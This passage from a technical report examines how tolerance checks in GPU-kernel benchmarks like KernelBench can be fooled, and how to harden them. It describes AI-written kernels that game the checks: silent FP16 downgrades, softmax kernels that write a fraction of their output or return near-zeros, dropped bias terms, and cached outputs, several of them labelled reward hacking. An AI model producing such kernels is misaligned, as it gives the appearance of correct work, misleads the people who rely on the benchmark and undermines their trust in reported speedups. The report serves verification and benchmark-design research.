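If the entries instead follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, positive and negative products largely cancel, and the typical size of the result is only 64. Rounding the inputs to FP16 gives an error of about 0.02, which is larger than before because the entries are larger.

With rtol and atol both at 10⁻², the allowance for a result of 64 is 0.65, and the element passes. For a result close to zero, the allowance is little more than the atol of 0.01, so an error of 0.02 fails. Only about 1% of the elements fail, because results this small are rare. But torch.allclose requires every element to pass, and a 4096 × 4096 output has almost 17 million elements. The kernel that passed on uniform inputs with an error 1,800 times below the limit is therefore now certain to fail under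 the same tolerance.

The table gives the typical error for each downgrade on its own and the share of elements that fail. Any share above zero is enough to reject a kernel with a large output.

| Downgrade | Uniform inputs: error | Fail at 10⁻² | Fail at 10⁻⁴ | Normal inputs: error | Fail at 10⁻² | Fail at 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs rounded to FP16 or TF32 | 0.006 | none | none | 0.02 | 1% | 80% |
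| Inputs rounded to BF16 | 0.045 | none | 2% | 0.15 | 14% | 97% |
| FP16 total, one term at a time | 74 | all | all | 0.6 | about half | 99% |
| FP16 total, added in pairs | 0.35 | none | about 75% | 0.05 | 3% | 90% |
| Output stored in FP16 | 0.2 | none | 70% | 0.013 | none | 70% |

Unlike the other downgrades, storing the output in FP16 produces an error that is always proportional to the result. The relative error is at most 4.9 × 10⁻⁴, so within FP16's normal range this downgrade always passes at a tolerance of 10⁻². At 10⁻⁴ it can fail, but only on outputs of magnitude 0.5 or more, because the absolute tolerance covers the rounding error on smaller ones. A layer whose outputs all lie between −0.5 and 0.5 can therefore store them in FP16 and always pass KernelBench's current FP32 check.

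With mean-zero inputs, a tighter tolerance can also reject a genuine FP32 kernel. A kernel that adds the same products from left to right in FP32 has a typical error of about 0.00007, close to the atol of 0.0001. It would exceed the allowed error on fewer than one element in a thousand, but with millions of elements that is enough to reject it.

So a tolerance of 10⁻² can catch an FP16 downgrade and a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ can miss one. The result depends as much on the test inputs as on the tolerance, and sources disagree about which inputs KernelBench uses. *Measuring the Checker* found that 78.6% of its injected precision faults escape the check at 10⁻². It describes the official inputs as uniform between 0 and 1, as does *KernelBench-Verified*, but Scaling Intelligence Lab's post on version 0.1 gives the standard normal distribution as the default. A kernel that rounds its inputs to FP16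 would pass this 4,096-term test with the uniform inputs but fail it with the normal ones.

### Documented downgrades in generated code

In published cases, optimizers have passed a loose tolerance by switching to FP16 or TF32. The cases differ in whether the developers permitted the downgrade and whether they reported it or someone else found it.

The clearest example is in the Stanford group's post, *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn't Mean to Publish (Yet)*. The group searched for kernels with OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on an NVIDIA L40S GPU, with a tolerance of 10⁻². Its best convolution kernel reached 179.9% of the speed of PyTorch's FP32 convolution. The task applies 96 filters of size 11 × 11 to 100 colour images, so each output element is a sum of 363 products.

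The published history of the search shows that in round 2, the model turned the convolution into a matrix multiplication on FP16 tensor cores, and the running time fell from 7.54 to 3.46 milliseconds. In round 11, it proposed removing a "hi/lo decomposition" if the accuracy was still acceptable. This technique represents each FP32 number as the sum of two FP16 numbers, one for the leading digits and one for the remainder, and recovers most of the lost precision but requires extra multiplications. The time initially rose from 1.07 to 1.21 milliseconds after that change, but the final kernel, at 0.795 milliseconds, has no such correction. With a tolerance of 10⁻², the search had no reason to spend time on precision that wasn't needed to pass the check.

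The kernel converts the image and the filter weights to FP16 as it loads them into on-chip memory, but it keeps the running totals in FP32 and writes an FP32 output. With PyTorch's default initial weights, the method used for the dot product gives a typical error between 0.0001 and 0.0002, at most one-fiftieth of the tolerance at the time. The kernel has 29 million outputs, so it would almost certainly fail KernelBench's current FP32 check, which allows an error of 0.0001 for outputs near zero.

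The group disclosed the downgrade, which its rules allowed, and published the code. The 179.9% figure is still hard to interpret. PyTorch uses TF32 for convolutions by default, so unless the group changed that setting, the "FP32" baseline was also using tensor cores, and the format change explains less of the speedup than it seems to.

In *KernelOPT*, Poddar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), engineers at Red Hat, ran a system of several language-model agents, driven by Claude Sonnet 4.6, on all 250 KernelBench tasks on H200 GPUs. On one matrix multiplication task, the system casts the inputs to FP16 and accumulates in FP32, with a reported speedup of 2.89x. The paper lists 17 tasks on which the generated code uses FP16 inputs, permits TF32 or leaves the precision unspecified. The abstract states that the gains include changes of arithmetic precision.

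The system's instructions contradict each other. They warn the agent that plans optimizations against using TF32 and against casting matrix inputs to BF16, but they recommend that the agent that writes the code switch TF32 on for some matrix multiplications. Poddar and colleagues point out the conflict and conclude that the numerical checks, rather than any rule about precision, determine which kernels the system keeps.

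Those checks are looser than their headline tolerance suggests. Newly generated code has to match PyTorch at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on two random inputs. During the later search, the tolerance loosens to 10⁻³ on three inputs, and the reference may itself be generated code. The final check of the whole model starts at 10⁻⁴, but a model that fails is checked again against an FP64 reference. It then passes if its largest error is at most 10 times that of PyTorch's FP32 result, at most 0.005, or at most a thousandth of the largest output.

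The last condition makes the check much looser for matrix multiplication. In the mean-zero example, the largest element of a 4096 × 4096 output would be about 350, so the rule would allow an error of up to 0.35 on every element, including those near zero. Rounding the inputs to FP16 causes an error of at most about 0.1, so a kernel that fails the first comparison on 80% of its elements would pass the second.

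In *CuTeGen*, Saba, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their kernel-writing system with an earlier one, CudaForge, and examined the kernels behind CudaForge's reported speedups. CudaForge had lowered the precision in 24% of those cases, often by using FP16 or BF16 inputs with FP32 accumulation. CuTeGen's prompts tell the model to preserve precision. Saba and colleagues have an interest in this result because CudaForge competes with their own system. They report an average speedup over PyTorch of 0.89 for CudaForge and 1.71 for CuTeGen. But others can verify the claim about precision, because a cast is visible in the source code.

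*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi et al., 2026) reports the largest count of precision downgrades. The NVIDIA team built a benchmark of 235 problems for the B200 GPU and ran its own optimizing agents on it. Precision downgrades were the most common exploit. The agents computed in a lower format, for example FP16 on an FP32 problem, and converted the result back. The team flagged 259 such kernels, which made up 6.4% of all submissions and 44% of the 589 it rejected for reward hacking. Only a third of the benchmark's problems are FP32. If the agents submitted equally often to every problem and all the downgrades were on FP32 problems, close to one in five submissions to those problems would be a downgrade.

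Lin and colleagues caught these exploits with run-time checks and a language model that reads the source code, and they list tighter tolerances as the defence against downgrades. They don't give the speedups of the rejected kernels. They allow a lower-precision format inside the kernel if the input and output types match and the result meets the tight tolerance, since some problems don't need all 32 bits. The count of 259 therefore depends on the tolerance, because the same cast is an exploit on one problem and an accepted optimization on another.

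*KernelBench-Verified* timed kernels from seven models on H200 GPUs, with a tolerance of 10⁻³, against PyTorch in FP32 and then against PyTorch with TF32 switched on. On tasks that chain several operations, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.67 to 0.88 with the TF32 baseline. Changing the baseline cut at least one model's speedup by half or more on 59 of the 250 tasks, mostly those dominated by matrix multiplication.

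A faster baseline lowers the measured speedup of every kernel, including those that stayed in FP32, so the drop does not show how many kernels used TF32. A second experiment gives a better idea of what the models can do, because both the kernels and PyTorch ran in BF16 and neither gained from a change of format. GPT-5.5 averaged a speedup of 1.63 on the same group of tasks, and *KernelBench-Verified* attributes the gain to fusing operations.

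Timing against a TF32 baseline removes the unearned gain from switching to TF32, but it also pushes a model toward TF32 even when the task specifies FP32. On an H100, the peak rate for matrix multiplication is more than seven times higher in TF32 than in FP32. A kernel that stays in FP32 can therefore hardly beat the baseline's time, and its extra accuracy earns no reward under a tolerance of 10⁻³.

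## How small outputs let code skip or approximate the work

A kernel that switches to FP16 still carries out the operation. But if every correct value is smaller in magnitude than atol, a kernel can skip the operation and pass by returning all zeros or other small numbers.

### A softmax that zeros satisfy

Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1 by taking the exponential of each number and dividing it by the sum of the row's exponentials. One KernelBench task applies it to 4,096 rows of 393,216 elements, so the correct weights average 1/393,216, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. With inputs uniform between 0 and 1, the largest weight is about 4.0 × 10⁻⁶.

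With both tolerances at 10⁻², the allowed error for an average element is 0.01 + 0.01 × 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, or about 0.01, which is about 3,900 times the correct value. With both at 10⁻⁴, it is 39 times the correct value. Zeros pass at both settings. At the looser setting, a kernel could also write 0.009 everywhere, which gives rows that sum to about 3,500 instead of 1.

The problem gets worse as rows get longer, because the weights shrink while atol stays the same. The table shows the allowance divided by the average correct weight. A value of 1 means the check allows an error as large as that average weight.

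| Elements per row | Average correct weight | Relative allowance at 10⁻² | Relative allowance at 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.6 × 10⁻² | 0.65 | 0.0065 |
| 1,024 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 | 0.10 |
| 16,384 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 164 | 1.6 |
| 393,216 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,900 | 39 |

*Measuring the Checker* reports the same growth at a tolerance of 10⁻², with the largest relative error that the check cannot detect rising from 0.39 at 64 elements to 2,500 at 393,216. These figures are lower than the table's, apparently because they are relative to the largest weight rather than the average. For uniform inputs, an all-zero output starts to pass at roughly 200 elements per row with a tolerance of 10⁻² and at roughly 16,000 with 10⁻⁴. The larger tensors in version 0.1 of KernelBench therefore also weaken the check for operations like softmax.

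Log-softmax, which returns the logarithms of the same weights, is much easier to check. For this task the logarithms are close to −13, so the allowance at 10⁻² is about 0.14, equivalent to an error of about 15% in the weight. A weight of zero has a logarithm of minus infinity, so it fails. When *Measuring the Checker* injected faults into both operations, the tolerance let through 28 in softmax and 9 in log-softmax.

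Small outputs also hide precision downgrades. FP16 values near 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, well below the format's normal range, are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so storing this softmax in FP16 can change a weight by more than 1%. The absolute error is still more than 3,000 times smaller than an atol of 10⁻⁴.

### Two kernels that didn't do the work

Agarwal and colleagues looked for tasks of this kind among the first 60 single-operation problems of KernelBench, which they ran in BF16 on A100 GPUs. An output of all zeros meets the BF16 tolerance of 10⁻² on four of these problems and the FP32 tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on two.

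| Task | Largest correct output | Zeros pass at 10⁻² | Zeros pass at 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 4.02 × 10⁻⁶ | yes | yes |
| Division by the norm of the whole tensor | 3.98 × 10⁻⁵ | yes | yes |
| Minimum along one axis | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | yes | no |
| Division of each row by its norm | 6.8 × 10⁻³ | yes | no |

Two of the kernels that their models generated for the softmax task had passed the check without computing a softmax.

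One of them, scored at 1.741×, normalised each row in separate chunks of 1,024 elements. Each of the 384 chunks in a row summed to 1, so the row summed to 384 instead of 1. The typical weight was therefore about 0.001 instead of 0.0000025, but this was still only a tenth of the BF16 tolerance. Agarwal and colleagues regarded this kernel as their best result for two days, until the row sums revealed the error. The kernel would have failed under the FP32 tolerance, because an error of 0.001 is ten times that limit.

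The other kernel scored 283×. It wrote only 0.3% of its output, and its rows summed to 0.0026. Both figures fit a kernel that writes values of about the right size to a single block of 1,024 elements per row, or 0.26% of the row. Agarwal and colleagues investigated it only because the speedup was physically impossible. For this task, a softmax has to read and write a total of about 6.4 gigabytes in BF16. That takes at least 4.3 milliseconds at the 1.5 terabytes per second they consider achievable on an A100, so a valid 283-fold speedup would need a baseline slower than 1.2 seconds.

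KernelBench's static check for cheating missed both kernels because it searches the source for calls to library routines, and these kernels made none. Both kernels were ordinary samples rather than the output of an optimizer. Agarwal and colleagues did no training and sampled at a temperature of 0.8 (a setting that controls how random a model's choices are). The fastest kernel that passed their full verification had a speedup of 3.057×, so a speed reward would have been more than ninety times as large for the 283× kernel.

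Even garbage can pass as the output of a softmax when the correct values are far below the tolerance. *Case Study* (2026), by Wafer, a company that builds kernel-writing agents, describes a kernel that fused a matrix multiplication, dropout and a softmax over 16,384 classes for AMD's MI300X. The kernel requested 256 bytes more shared memory than the GPU has. The driver ran it anyway, and it returned garbage in 0.020 milliseconds, for a reported speedup of 104.89×. The correct weights are about 6 × 10⁻⁵, and the garbage passed at a tolerance of 10⁻³. As with the 283× kernel, someone noticed because the speed was implausible. When Wafer ran the kernel through its existing defences again, it still passed.

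In both investigations, an implausibly large speedup revealed the fault. The chunked kernel's 1.741× speedup looked like the result of good engineering, and an optimizer that learned to produce modest speedups this way would be much harder to notice.

### Dropped terms

A kernel can also compute most of the answer and leave out a part small enough to fall within the tolerance. The output itself can be any size.

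A fully connected layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix and adds a constant, the bias, to each output. By default, PyTorch draws each bias at random between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs. With 16,384 inputs, the limit is 1/128, or about 0.0078. A kernel that never adds the bias is therefore wrong by at most 0.0078 on any element, so it passes a check with an atol of 0.01 on every draw, whatever the output is. With an atol of 10⁻⁴, it fails on about 98% of the outputs. If the layer has only 4,096 inputs, the biases reach 0.0156, and the kernel fails even with an atol of 0.01.

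Several faults in *Measuring the Checker* work this way. One drops a single value from an average over an 11 × 11 window. If all values are below 1, the average changes by at most 1/121, or 0.0083, which is again less than 0.01. Others drop the last term of a long dot product or the correction from Kahan summation.

Code can also skip the end of a long calculation once the results round to zero. One KernelBench task computes cumulative products along rows of 32,768 numbers between 0 and 1. The running product shrinks so fast that FP32 rounds it to exactly zero within about 150 elements. *KernelBench-Verified* describes a GPT-5.5 kernel that fills the output with zeros in advance and stops each row when the product reaches zero, for a speedup of 4.3×. It classes this kernel as a reward hack, which seems harsh because the kernel is correct for finite inputs. Once the product is exactly zero,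 every later product is also zero unless the row contains an infinity or a NaN (the marker for an undefined result).

A much cruder version would pass at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. With these inputs, the product is almost certain to be below 10⁻⁴ after 30 elements in every row, so a kernel could compute those 30 and leave the other 32,738 at zero. This version is also wrong for ordinary finite inputs, such as a row of numbers close to 1.

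Kernels that use incorrect algebra can also produce outputs within tolerance. In the same audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged eight fast kernels that the other judge, GPT-5.5, did not. *KernelBench-Verified* reports that these kernels simplify transposed convolutions incorrectly but stay within tolerance on all four of its test input sets.

### Outputs that hardly depend on the input

If an output barely changes from one set of inputs to the next, a kernel can ignore the inputs and return the usual value, even when that value isn't small.

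A wrong calculation can still give nearly the right average over a large tensor. KernelBench's hinge-loss task compares a 32,768 × 32,768 table of predictions with 32,768 targets, each +1 or −1, and averages the result into one number. Kimi K2.6 wrote a kernel that wrongly applies the targets to the table's rows instead of its columns, but it passed every input set in *KernelBench-Verified* and scored 8.3×. With the task's standard random inputs, the two averages typically differ by about 0.00001, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would not have caught the mistake either. The correct loss is always close to 1, with a typical deviation of 0.003. KernelBench's original tolerance of 10⁻² allows an error of 0.02 here, so a kernel that returns 1 without reading its inputs would pass.

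Caching exploits the same weakness. *CUDA-L1* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to optimize CUDA code, found generated programs that stored an output and returned it for new inputs. This should fail, but in a few cases it passed because the old and new outputs were close enough at every position.

For *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), METR removed tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, varied too little between random seeds, or were too uniform along an axis. These filters removed 45 of the 250 tasks by METR's count, or 43 by the KernelBench team's. The removed patterns included mean(softmax(x)), which always equals one divided by the number of elements, and relu(x − 2), which is zero for every input below 2. METR kept some tasks by varying the model's weights or the spread of the inputs, and thought many of the removed tasks could be repaired similarly.

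Later projects adopted versions of these filters. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) uses the same range of ±0.01 and also excludes tasks whose outputs have a standard deviation below 0.01 across seeds. *KernelFoundry* (2026) reports that the filters for small range, small variation and weak dependence on the input leave 223 tasks. It describes the filter for uniformity along an axis as too strict, because an output with only two entries along an axis can easily have a low standard deviation along that axis.

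For KernelBench version 0.1, Scaling Intelligence Lab kept the tasks that reflect real use, repaired others, and replaced a task only if it could find no fix. One repaired task had applied a softmax after a global mean, which produced an output of all ones. Keeping operations like softmax is reasonable, since real models apply it to long rows and a benchmark without such operations would measure less.

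*KernelBench-Verified* found that the correct output of three remaining tasks is zero for every input. One of them takes the maximum of each row, which leaves one number per row, and then subtracts that number's mean, which is the number itself. GPT-5.5 exploited this in all three tasks with kernels that return zeros, for speedups of 71×, 34× and 235×. Those kernels are correct, so no correctness check can reject them, and the only remedy is to drop or change the tasks. *KernelBench-Verified* identified the tasks by running every reference with three random seeds on each of its four input sets and looking for outputs that never changed. Testing on the standard inputs alone flagged more tasks, mostly deep untrained networks whose outputs were within FP32 rounding noise.

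### Measuring the error against the size of the output

The direct remedy for a fixed atol is an allowance that shrinks with the output. Agarwal and colleagues use two ratios:

- the Frobenius norm of the error (the square root of the sum of its squared elements) divided by the Frobenius norm of the correct output, which must be below 0.02;
- the largest error divided by the largest correct value, which must be below 0.05.

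Multiplying both outputs by a constant changes neither ratio, so small outputs gain nothing. Zeros score exactly 1 on both, far above the limits.

A kernel can satisfy both limits on these ratios while getting many small outputs wrong. If the correct outputs follow a standard normal distribution, it could replace every value between −0.11 and 0.11, about 9% of the elements, with zero. The ordinary check with a tolerance of 10⁻² would reject that. The limits, which Agarwal and colleagues chose for BF16, are also too loose to enforce FP32. Rounding the inputs to FP16 in the earlier mean-zero dot product gives a ratio of only about 0.0003, so an FP32 task needs much smaller limits.

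*MetaKernelBench* has a stricter rule with no fixed atol. It recomputes the reference in FP64 and accepts a kernel if

largest error ≤ 3 × max(largest error of the PyTorch reference, ε × largest correct value)

where ε, the machine epsilon, is twice the unit roundoff. For the long softmax in BF16, the term with ε gives an allowance of about 9 × 10⁻⁸, which is 100,000 times tighter than an atol of 0.01. The other term can loosen the rule again. If the reference itself is wrong by a third of the largest output, zeros pass.

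Some production tests need the same correction. Shi cites mixture-of-experts tests at AMD with an atol of 100 and a test in Liger-Kernel with an atol of 10,000, which accept zeros wherever the correct outputs stay below those numbers. An AMD proposal would replace the fixed 100 with a tolerance proportional to the largest reference value, rounded down to a power of two. This rule and the one in *MetaKernelBench* still base every element's tolerance on the largest element, so a single huge output can hide errors in all the others.

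### Fraction written and output invariants

Agarwal and colleagues add two checks. One measures the share of the output that isn't zero and compares it with the same share in the reference, because some correct outputs contain many zeros. For example, their fast kernel for multiplying upper-triangular matrices correctly writes only 50.01% of its output.

The other check tests an invariant, a property that every correct output must have. For example, each row of a softmax sums to 1, and a row divided by its norm has a norm of 1. Many operations, such as the minimum along an axis, have no convenient invariant.

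Agarwal and colleagues claim that the error ratios, the fraction written and the invariants would each detect both of their bad kernels. But the fraction written can't detect the chunked kernel, which fills its whole output. The table shows the results of all the checks on the long softmax, and includes an additional kernel that ignores its input and writes 1/393,216 everywhere.

| Output | Tolerance 10⁻² | Tolerance 10⁻⁴ | Fraction written | Row sums | Error ratios |
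|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | passes | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| 0.3% written (283×) | passes | probably passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Chunks of 1,024 (1.741×) | passes | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| 1/393,216 everywhere | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails |

The constant output has the right row sums and no gaps, but with uniform inputs its error ratios are about 0.27 and 0.37. Checking invariants and the fraction of the output written takes little compute and helps catch accidents and lazy shortcuts. But an optimizer can learn to pass these checks without doing the computation, so they can't replace a proper measure of error.

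### Rescaling the task

A task's author can also choose weights and inputs that keep the outputs well above atol, though even someone who knows about the problem can easily get this wrong. In Agarwal and colleagues' first draft of DLRM-Bench, a set of 12 kernel tasks from recommender systems, one task's largest output was 0.0125, only 1.25 times the BF16 tolerance. Errors in all but the few largest elements would mostly have gone undetected. After they changed how they initialised the embedding tables, every task's largest output was at least 38.9 times the tolerance.

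Rescaling helps less with softmax, because its weights sum to 1 whatever the inputs are. With standard normal inputs, the largest weight in the long softmax rises to about 6 × 10⁻⁴, so an output of all zeros would fail at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. But only about one element in 66,000 would exceed the tolerance. A kernel could still pass by computing those elements correctly and leaving the rest at zero, so such a task needs a different measure of error.

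A tester can find the affected tasks by running each reference once and comparing its largest output with atol. Veit advises calibrating a check with deliberately bad implementations. The tester can easily do this here by submitting all zeros, a constant, and the output from a previous input to see whether the check rejects them.

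## Choosing test inputs and shapes

A tolerance check can reject a kernel only on an input where the kernel's output is wrong. Whether the tests include such an input depends on the values the tester draws and the size of the tensors.

### What random draws can show

Suppose a kernel's error exceeds the tolerance on a fraction p of the inputs that the test generator can produce. One random draw misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws all miss it with probability

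(1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of inputs that expose the fault (p) | Chance that 5 draws miss it | Chance that 100 draws miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | practically zero |
| 10% | 59% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 95% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 90% |

KernelBench tests each kernel on five random inputs. Passing all five rules out, at 95% confidence, only faults that show on more than 45% of inputs. Passing a hundred lowers that threshold to 3%.

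Each draw is a whole tensor, though, so a rare value has many chances to appear if the tensor is large. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026), a study of bugs in published GPU libraries, describes a fault that appears only when an input exactly equals a threshold. The hardshrink function should return zero for inputs of magnitude up to the threshold, 0.5 by default, and leave larger inputs unchanged. The version in attorch, an open-source library, also leaves inputs equal to the threshold unchanged. A typical FP32 generator returns multiples of 2⁻²⁴ between 0 and 1, so it produces exactly 0.5 about once in 17 million values. Five tensors of a million elements each would miss the fault about 74% of the time. One tensor the size of KernelBench's ReLU input, with 1.6 billion elements, would almost certainly expose it. A tester could also expose it by adding a single 0.5 by hand.

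In Ouyang and colleagues' comparison of 5 and 100 inputs, no kernel passed on some draws and failed on others. This suggests that p, the chance that one random input exposes a fault, was close to 0 or 1 for nearly all of those kernels, so extra draws made no difference. But p depends on the test generator as well as the kernel. If a fault affects half of all inputs in real use but none that the generator produces, p is zero and the test will miss the fault however many inputs the tester draws.

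### Faults that positive inputs hide

Inputs drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 can hide errors in kernels for many neural-network operations. ReLU changes only negative numbers, so a kernel that omits it still gives exactly the right output on positive inputs. *KernelBench-Verified* found a GPT-5.5 kernel for the ReLU task that returns its input unchanged, for a speedup of 374×. When the signs of the inputs were reversed, the kernel's error reached 1.0.

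A softmax kernel can have a less obvious fault of this kind. The exponential of any number above about 88.7 is too large for FP32, so a well-written kernel subtracts the largest number in the row from every element before taking exponentials. This leaves the mathematical result unchanged and keeps every exponential at or below 1. A kernel can save time by skipping the subtraction. When all inputs are below 1, no exponential exceeds 2.72, so no number of draws can reveal the omission, as *Measuring the Checker* points out.

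Switching to a standard normal distribution exposes the deleted ReLU but not the unprotected softmax, because even among billions of normal values the largest is only about 6, which is too small to overflow the exponential. It also fails to expose a kernel that starts from 0 instead of minus infinity when finding a row's maximum. That kernel is wrong only if every value in the row is negative, which has probability 2⁻¹⁰²⁴ for a row of 1,024 normal values.

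| Fault | Uniform, 0 to 1 | Standard normal | Uniform, −1 to 0 | Uniform, −201 to −200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU deleted | missed | found | found | found |
| Maximum of 1,024 values starts from 0 | missed | missed | found at 10⁻⁴, missed at 10⁻² | found |
| Softmax without the subtraction | missed | missed | missed | found |

In the last column, the unprotected softmax fails because every exponential rounds to zero, so the kernel divides zero by zero. The second row has mixed results because the largest of 1,024 values between −1 and 0 is typically about −0.001, so returning 0 gives an error of only about 0.001.

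Changing the scale of the inputs can also expose bad numerical methods. One GPT-5.5 kernel in *KernelBench-Verified* computes a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This needs only one pass over the data, but the result can lose most of its significant digits when the two terms are nearly equal. On the standard inputs, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴. It rose to 0.236 with inputs three times as large and to 0.089 with inputs a hundredth of the size.

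Some faults are detectable only when a particular element is large enough to affect the result. A kernel that drops the last term of a 4,096-term sum of similar positive numbers changes the result by about 0.02%, which is within a tolerance of 10⁻². If the last term is as large as all the others together, the same kernel loses half the sum. The rule inventory in *Measuring the Checker* lists a large value in the last position as the input that exposes several faults, including skipped final loop steps and maxima that ignore the final row.

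Inputs aimed at particular faults can't replace ordinary random ones. In *Measuring the Checker*, 90 of the injected faults showed up only on dense random inputs. A tensor that is mostly zeros can hide a kernel that reads the wrong element, because the right and wrong elements are usually both zero.

### How harsh an input can be

Larger input values expose more faults, but they eventually make correct kernels fail too. *Measuring the Checker* found that, on a reduction of 4,096 terms, mixed-sign inputs scaled by 300 made a correct FP32 kernel exceed the tolerance of 10⁻². With same-sign inputs, the kernel stayed within tolerance at much larger scales.

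The 4,096-term dot product from the discussion of FP16 shows why. With standard normal entries, the results have a typical size of 64, and adding from left to right in FP32 gives a typical error of 0.00007. Now multiply one of the two vectors by 300:

- The typical result grows to about 19,000 and the typical error to about 0.02. For most elements the allowance is around 200, so the error doesn't matter.
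- A few results still cancel to almost zero. Their allowance is little more than the atol of 0.01, and an error of 0.02 exceeds it.
- About four elements in 100,000 fail, and one is enough to reject the kernel.

With entries between 0 and 1, the same scaling gives a result of about 307,000, an allowance of about 3,000 and an error of about 0.3. The terms don't cancel, so the allowance and the error grow together, and the kernel passes at any scale until the numbers overflow.

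A tighter tolerance lowers the limit on the scale of mixed-sign inputs. The error is proportional to the scale, so cutting atol from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ lowers the limit from about 300 to about 3. Even at a scale of 1, the error of a plain left-to-right kernel exceeds the tighter tolerance on a few elements.

A fuzzer, a program that generates random test inputs, can easily produce inputs that cause correct kernels to be rejected. *Measuring the Checker* reconstructed a fuzzer from Sarkar's account, with magnitudes spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over six powers of ten, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times. This is good evidence against the reconstruction but weak evidence against Sarkar's own fuzzer. *Measuring the Checker* states that no code was released, but Sarkar links to public code and reports no false rejections on the correct kernels. The defaults in Sarkar's *Test-Input Generation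 for Tensor Programs* (2026) also cover a far narrower range, with values drawn uniformly between −10 and 10. *Measuring the Checker* reports making a similar mistake in its audit of *KernelBench-Verified*, where an early version guessed that the inputs were normally distributed and scaled by 10,000, and got false rejections that the real inputs don't cause.

The practical safeguard is to run kernels known to be correct, preferably with different orders of summation, on every proposed input and discard any input that one of them fails. Even inputs that look careful need this check. In *Measuring the Checker*, a language model wrote targeted inputs from instructions that stated the safe magnitudes, and 6% of its input suites still rejected a correct kernel.

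### Checking one output for every input

KernelBench uses differential testing, which compares a kernel with a reference on sample inputs and checks every element of the output for each input. In *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) present DIRIGO, a tool that instead checks one element of the output for every possible input. They expect this to work because a fault that only very unusual inputs trigger will often affect most of the output when it occurs.

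DIRIGO works in four steps:

1. It runs the reference and the candidate and records every PyTorch operation and kernel launch. It repeats the runs with different tensors to check that each program's record stays the same.
2. It merges the two records and removes opening operations that both programs share.
3. It executes each kernel symbolically, which means that it builds formulas instead of computing numbers. The thread number is also a symbol, so one symbolic run can stand for millions of threads. It splits the run only where the code treats some threads differently.
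4. It picks an output element and works backwards to every input that affects it. This gives one formula for the reference and one for the candidate, and a solver (Z3) searches for input values that make them differ.

If the solver finds such values, DIRIGO runs both programs on them and reports a fault only if the actual outputs differ by much more than the tolerance.

One kernel in the study shows what random inputs can miss. The task computes a transposed convolution, takes the minimum over 16 channels, adds up 64 of these minima, and applies GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is nearly flat at zero for inputs well below zero. The candidate's summing loop stops one step early, so it adds only 32 of the 64 values. For an output element with bias b, DIRIGO has to compare

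GELU(S₆₄) + b with GELU(S₃₂) + b

where S₆₄ and S₃₂ are the full and half sums. On KernelBench's inputs, the half sum lies roughly between −10 and −4, where GELU returns almost zero. The full sum is lower still, so both programs return nearly b. The difference exceeds 10⁻² only if the half sum is above about −2.7. In 400,000 simulated output elements the half sum never rose above −3.7, and the largest difference was 5 × 10⁻⁴. The current FP32 tolerance of 10⁻⁴ might well have caught this kernel, but the original tolerance had almost no chance.

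Biberstein and colleagues ran DIRIGO on 6,988 AI-written solutions from the AI CUDA Engineer dataset. The solutions were for KernelBench's chained-operation tasks, and differential testing had marked all of them correct.

| Outcome | Programs |
|---|---|
| Faulty | 600 |
| Every element checked was correct (at least 5 elements) | 3,341 |
| Ran out of time | 1,175 |
| Used features that DIRIGO doesn't support | 1,872 |

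DIRIGO found 374 of the 600 faults during symbolic execution, before it compared any outputs. These faults break the GPU's programming rules, for example when two threads race for the same memory or a kernel reads outside a tensor. A kernel with such a fault may still give the right answer on most runs. The other 226 kernels compute a different function from the reference, so 226 is the better estimate of how many programs return wrong values for some input. Many of the 226 are near-duplicates, since 135 of them add, drop or reorder an operation on just three tasks.

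The first output element that DIRIGO sampled revealed the fault in 218 of the 226 wrong functions. DIRIGO reported 97.3% of all 600 faults within two minutes.

DIRIGO has several limits that matter for its use in a reward. It needs fixed shapes, and the sequence of operations must not depend on tensor values. It could not confirm another 221 mismatches on the real programs, so it left them out of the count. Checking every output element is also slow. DIRIGO fully verified 1,646 programs, but some would take years. Most importantly, it treats floating-point numbers as exact real numbers. A kernel that casts its inputs to FP16 therefore has the same formula as one that stays in FP32, so DIRIGO can't detect a precision downgrade.

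Vu and Tan's tool, RACER, also builds exact formulas, so it shares that last limit. It compares two GPU programs over the whole output and reuses a proof for elements with the same structure. On 2,408 kernels from 41 open-source repositories, it found 82 bugs, 76 of them new. Vu and Tan estimate that a tester who ran every possible input would still catch only 47 of the 82. Most of the other 35 depend on what was left in memory or on the timing of threads, write outside the output tensor, or cause errors smaller than the tolerance. For example, one kernel for instance normalisation recovers a variance by adding a small constant that it should subtract. The error can be too small for a numerical comparison to reject, but RACER detects it because the two formulas differ.

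### Sizes that leave a remainder

A kernel divides its work into blocks of fixed size, say 1,024 elements. A row of 393,216 elements, as in KernelBench's softmax task, fills exactly 384 blocks. A row of 1,025 elements fills one block and puts a single element in a second, so the kernel needs extra code to handle the 1,023 unused positions. That code never runs when every test size is a multiple of the block size.

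Three mistakes are common there:

- The kernel rounds the number of blocks down instead of up. With 1,025 elements it launches one block and never computes the last element.
- It doesn't check whether a position is inside the tensor, so the last block writes past the end. Vu and Tan found a kernel in the flash-linear-attention library that writes 4,096 results for an output of 64 elements. The 64 are correct, so a comparison of outputs passes even at this size, and only a memory checker would notice the other 4,032.
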